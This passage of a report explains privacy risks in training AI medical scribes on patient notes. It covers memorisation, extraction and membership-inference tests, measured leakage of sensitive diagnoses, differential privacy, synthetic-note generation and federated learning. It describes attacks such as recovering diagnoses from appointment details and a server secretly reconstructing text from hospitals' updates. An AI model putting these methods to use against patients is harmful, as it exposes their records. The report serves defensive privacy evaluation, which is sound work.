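Using an outside model adds another risk, because the developer has to send it the real notes. Wang and colleagues chose published reports partly because HIPAA made it hard to give real patient data to GPT models. Das and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn 80 hospital summaries from MIMIC-IV into conversations. Under PhysioNet's rule about outside companies, whether that was allowed depends on which service they used. MIMIC also bans sharing derived data, so these conversations can't be released as freely as MedSynth.

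A hospital generating conversations from its own notes can lower these risks by running the model on its own computers and giving it only a short list of facts from each note. Before releasing the conversations, the hospital can search them for phrases copied from the notes and have someone try to match them to patients. These tests can find leaks but can't prove that none remain. For a guarantee, the hospital would need a generator trained under a mathematical limit on what it can reveal about any one patient.

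## Training on real records with limits on what the model can reveal

A language model trained on the transcript of Maria's visit may reproduce parts of it when someone types the right words, even though the model doesn't store the transcript as a file. Researchers call this memorisation. A hospital can delete Maria's recording on schedule and still hold a model that may repeat what she said.

### How researchers test for memorisation

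An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce text from its training data. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) defines a passage as extractable if the model produces it word for word when given the text that preceded it in training. A tester could type "Patient works at Harlow Foods in" and see whether the model continues with "Ashby Falls". The model must pick the most likely next word each time, so that it can't produce a match through a lucky random choice.

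Output that matches a training record can still be a good guess, since almost any model would finish "denies chest pain at" with "rest". Testers therefore plant canaries in the training data, random invented details such as a made-up patient's phone number. A model can't work out a random phone number from general medical knowledge, so if it produces the planted one, it has memorised it.

A membership inference test checks whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about text they saw in training. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the classic method, in which the attacker trains models on data they control, learns how confidence differs between seen and unseen records, and looks for the same pattern in the target model. Small groups of patients are more exposed because models trained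 on their records tend to memorise more.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker needs to know a good deal about Maria already, but a positive answer can still reveal where she received care. If the training data came from an addiction clinic, her presence in it is sensitive by itself. Membership inference also helps with extraction. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), models invent plausible patients, so an attacker who extracts a note needs a way to check that it is real.

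### What models trained on clinical text give away

The most realistic measurements come from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes from 192 small American family practices that still contained patients' names. Then they gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note. GPT-5 judged whether the note disclosed a sensitive diagnosis.

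Each score below is the chance that the model ranks a patient with the diagnosis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus name and some medication | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor, practice location | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
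| The same, plus the opening sections of the last note | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The method in the third row requires no medical knowledge, only details that billing staff, relatives or anyone who sees an appointment reminder might have. With those details, 96% of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's real notes. The copied text came from nearly three notes on average, so one appointment could expose several years of visits.

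The researchers also tested similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. These patients' scores with appointment details were about 0.6 for abortion and 0.5 for HIV, so most of the leak came from memorisation rather than guessing from age and sex.

These figures probably overstate the privacy risk. The scores exclude generated notes that never mentioned the diagnosis, which were about two-thirds of the notes for abortion and HIV. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and 36% of the copied text was standard wording such as lists of normal findings. The team also tested a model that only continues text, not a finished product. However, repeated text made memorisation worse, and such repetition is normal in clinics because doctors often copy passages from one note into the next.

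A scribe could memorise details that it never writes in a note. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies identifiers that appear only in a model's training inputs, not in the answers it learns to give. Maria's transcript is a training input, so the scribe could memorise her brother's name even if every training note leaves him out. The paper did not test scribes.

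Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tried membership inference on Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records. They found limited but measurable leakage in preliminary tests.

Li, Qian and colleagues at Yale fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 hospital records to suggest diagnoses (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who already had the beginning of a patient's note. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of the note in 2.3% of cases. Given the first 500, it did so in 28% of cases, compared with 7% before fine-tuning.

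Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers. Most were dates and ages, but 901 were names, some of which may have been doctors'. A hand check of 200 outputs that closely matched the original notes found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, as well as 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use. Removing identifiers before training would therefore have reduced these disclosures but not prevented all of them.

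Fine-tuning raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. In a related medical model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Stopping at the seventh pass avoided further memorisation without reducing accuracy, but stopping early enough to prevent most memorisation would have made the model less accurate.

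### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, such as Maria's visit. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. If M is the training process and S is any set of possible results, then

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

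and the same must hold with D and D′ swapped. P means probability, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Maria's visit as without it, apart from the small allowance δ. With ε = 8, it can be about 2,980 times as likely.

The next table shows what this means for someone who suspects that Maria's visit was in the training data and then studies the model. It leaves out δ.

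| ε | Largest factor | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,980 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attackers usually do much worse. But at ε = 8, the mathematical guarantee alone rules out very little, so the evidence that such a model protects privacy has to come partly from tests with actual attacks.

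Delta (δ) is roughly the chance that the limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A process that picked one of 100,000 transcripts at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/100,000, even though it would expose one patient's entire conversation.

### Training with noise, step by step

Ordinary training computes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter changes that would reduce the model's error on an example. Private training changes this in four ways:

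1. The software computes a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit, C. If Maria's visit produces a gradient of length 4 and C is 1, the software divides it by 4.
2. It adds the gradients together and adds random noise, whose size is a multiple of C.
3. It divides the total by the number of examples in the batch and updates the model.
4. It keeps a running total of the privacy spent, and training stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

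Suppose a batch has 200 visits, C is 1 and the noise in any one direction is also about 1. If all the visits teach the model to put test orders under Plan, their combined push could be as large as 200, so the noise hardly matters. Maria's brother appears in only one visit, whose push is at most 1, so the noise can hide it. Unfortunately, the noise can also hide a rare drug that appears in only one visit. Private training therefore tends to preserve the format of a note better than knowledge about unusual patients.

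*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applies this method, with a gradient limit of 1, to a medical chatbot trained on doctor-patient dialogues. Three stages of training use the dialogues, and the total ε is the sum of the ε from each stage. ε also adds up when a hospital retrains its scribe. If the hospital uses Maria's visit every year at ε = 2, the simple total after four years is 8.

### Protecting one note or one patient

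The record in the definition can be a note, a conversation or everything about a patient. Bhujel's guarantee covers single training examples. If a patient has k notes and the guarantee covers one note at a time, the standard bound for the whole patient is k × ε, so the guarantee for that patient weakens as the number of notes grows.

Patients in the family practice data had 14 notes each on average. With ε = 1 per note, the bound for an average patient is 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. That is a weak guarantee, especially because the notes repeat one another. The noise might hide what Maria said about her brother in one visit, but not if her doctor copied it into ten notes.

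To protect a patient rather than a single note, the software has to combine all of the patient's gradients before applying the limit. The 378,035 notes would then count as 26,948 patients, and someone with 50 visits could influence the model no more than someone with one. The model learns less from the same data, so its quality drops. The limit also doesn't give relatives the same protection. If Maria, her mother and her sister-in-law all mention her brother's addiction, he appears in three patients' records, each with its own limit.

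### Term2Note

A hospital can use private training to produce synthetic notes and share those instead of the model. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, built a system called Term2Note to do this for hospital discharge notes. It has four steps:

1. Software splits each real note into up to six sections and lists the medical terms in each.
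2. An optional step converts each list into numbers, adds noise, and has a small language model turn the result back into terms. More than half of the notes contained a term found in no other note, so an exact list could identify someone.
3. A model with about a billion parameters, trained privately on 122,202 notes from MIMIC-IV, writes the sections in order from the terms.
4. The system writes several versions, and another model picks the one that reads most naturally. This uses up no more privacy because it involves only text that is already protected.

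Wu and colleagues tried ε values of 2, 5 and 8. To see how useful the notes were, they trained software to assign 20 broad diagnosis categories and tested it on real notes. The F1 scores, out of 100, are for the version that protects both terms and notes.

| Notes used for training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Real | 57.0 |
| Synthetic, no privacy limit | 49.2 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 52.3 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | 54.8 |
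| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 51.9 |

Adding noise can't really have improved the notes. The test used only 204 notes, and scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers split them. The results suggest that synthetic notes are somewhat less useful than real ones for this task, but they can't show how much quality is lost at each level of privacy.

Summarising is closer to a scribe's work. In one test, researchers trained a model to write the "Brief Hospital Course", a summary of the patient's stay, from the rest of the discharge note. They used more than 36,000 notes and skipped the step that picks the best version.

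| Score out of 100 | Real notes | Synthetic, no limit | Synthetic, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 27.3 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 7.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 50.9 | 46.1 | 48.0 |

Wu and colleagues call the gaps on ROUGE-2 and BERTScore relatively small, but ROUGE-1 fell by 42%. Synthetic notes made without a privacy limit did no better overall, so most of the loss seems to come from replacing real notes with synthetic ones, not from the noise added for privacy. A hospital that needs only a note-writing model might lose less by training it privately on the real notes, but the study did not make that comparison.

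Two physicians each reviewed 20 synthetic notes made at ε = 5, and both found mistakes. One found clinical problems in 11 of the 20. The other found omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, labelled as an antibiotic. An AI scribe trained on such notes could learn the error.

The privacy test was encouraging but small. The team planted five invented secrets, such as names and addresses, and repeated each 100 times in the training data. Without a privacy limit, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. At ε = 8, none did, although the formal guarantee gives practically no protection to something that appears 100 times. Even if 45% of such secrets leaked, a test of five would find no leaks about one time in 20.

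Wu and colleagues state that the privacy guarantee covers individual notes, not patients. It also doesn't cover MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same hospital, which they treated as public when training the model that rebuilds the term lists. Replacing MIMIC-III with published case summaries gave similar results, so a hospital could avoid that gap. The researchers have not tried the method on conversations, and they regard it as a research tool that needs validation before any clinical use.

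### Federated learning

Hospitals that don't want to pool their records can train a model together through federated learning, which works in rounds:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each sends back the changes to the parameters, but not the records.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and starts the next round with the new model.

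Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 visits, and local training changes one parameter by +0.02, +0.01 and −0.05 respectively. The average weighted by visits is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.05 = +0.01, so the shared model's parameter increases even though training on the smallest hospital's visits decreased it. If that hospital's doctors write terse notes while the others write full sentences, the shared model will probably write too much for them.

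*Flow of Knowledge* (2025) warns that differences between hospitals' data can make the shared model worse for everyone. Each hospital could correct for differences in style by fine-tuning its copy again on its own notes, and keep that version to itself.

The model files are also large. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so ten hospitals that send and receive the whole model in each of 50 rounds would move 16,000 GB. Teams usually reduce this traffic by training and sharing only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter.

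The updates that hospitals send in federated learning can reveal the records they came from. Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, simulated six hospitals and a server that secretly added a small module to the shared model. From the hospitals' updates, the server exactly reconstructed 27–75% of the 32-token passages. For discharge summaries, it recovered 65–70% when each update covered 64 passages and 27–29% when each covered 256.

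This was a worst case, because the model was tiny by current standards and the hospitals used no defences. The module added 1.4% to the model's size, so a hospital that compared the model with its published specification would have noticed it. Hospitals can also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the combined update. Neither measure stops the finished model from memorising Maria's visit, because federated learning changes only where the training happens. To prevent that, the hospitals also need differential privacy. According to a review cited in *Fed-XLM-R*, most federated health systems lack a formal privacy guarantee.

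There is little evidence that federated learning would work for AI scribes. The closest study, *Adapter-based Selective Knowledge Distillation for Federated Multi-domain Meeting Summarization* (2023), covers meeting summaries and is, by its own account, the first on that task. *LLM-driven Medical Report Generation via Communication-efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) covers reports written from medical images. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a larger project, in which three American health systems trained on 122,251 intensive care stays and kept most of the performance of training on pooled data. Those records were sequences of clinical events and included no conversations.

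### When the protection is worth the loss

Private training is most valuable when the model is used outside the hospital. If a scribe company trains a model on Maria's visit and sells it to other hospitals, a stranger who knows about her last appointment could try the attack from the family practice study. A model that stays inside the hospital is safer because its users already work under confidentiality rules, but it could still reveal information to a receptionist that the record system would not let them open. The hospital can reduce that risk by letting the scribe accept only recordings, not typed instructions.

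The noise also does less harm to large companies' models. With a million visits a year, these companies can train on thousands at a time, which makes the noise small relative to the patterns the visits share. A hospital with 2,000 recorded visits would have to accept much worse notes for the same ε. The hospital may do better to keep the model in-house, remove identifiers and copied passages before training, and stop training when accuracy stops improving. It can then test the trained model with canaries and with real patients' appointment details.

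Nobody appears to have published a comparison in which doctors rate notes from two AI scribes trained on the same real visits, one with differential privacy and one without, so vendors have little evidence for claiming that privacy does not reduce quality. Their claims about privacy also need checking. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make it impossible to identify anyone in a database. The agency published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help buyers judge such promises. A hospital should ask what the values of ε and δ are, whether they apply to a note or to a patient, and whether they account for every time the company has trained on the same visits.
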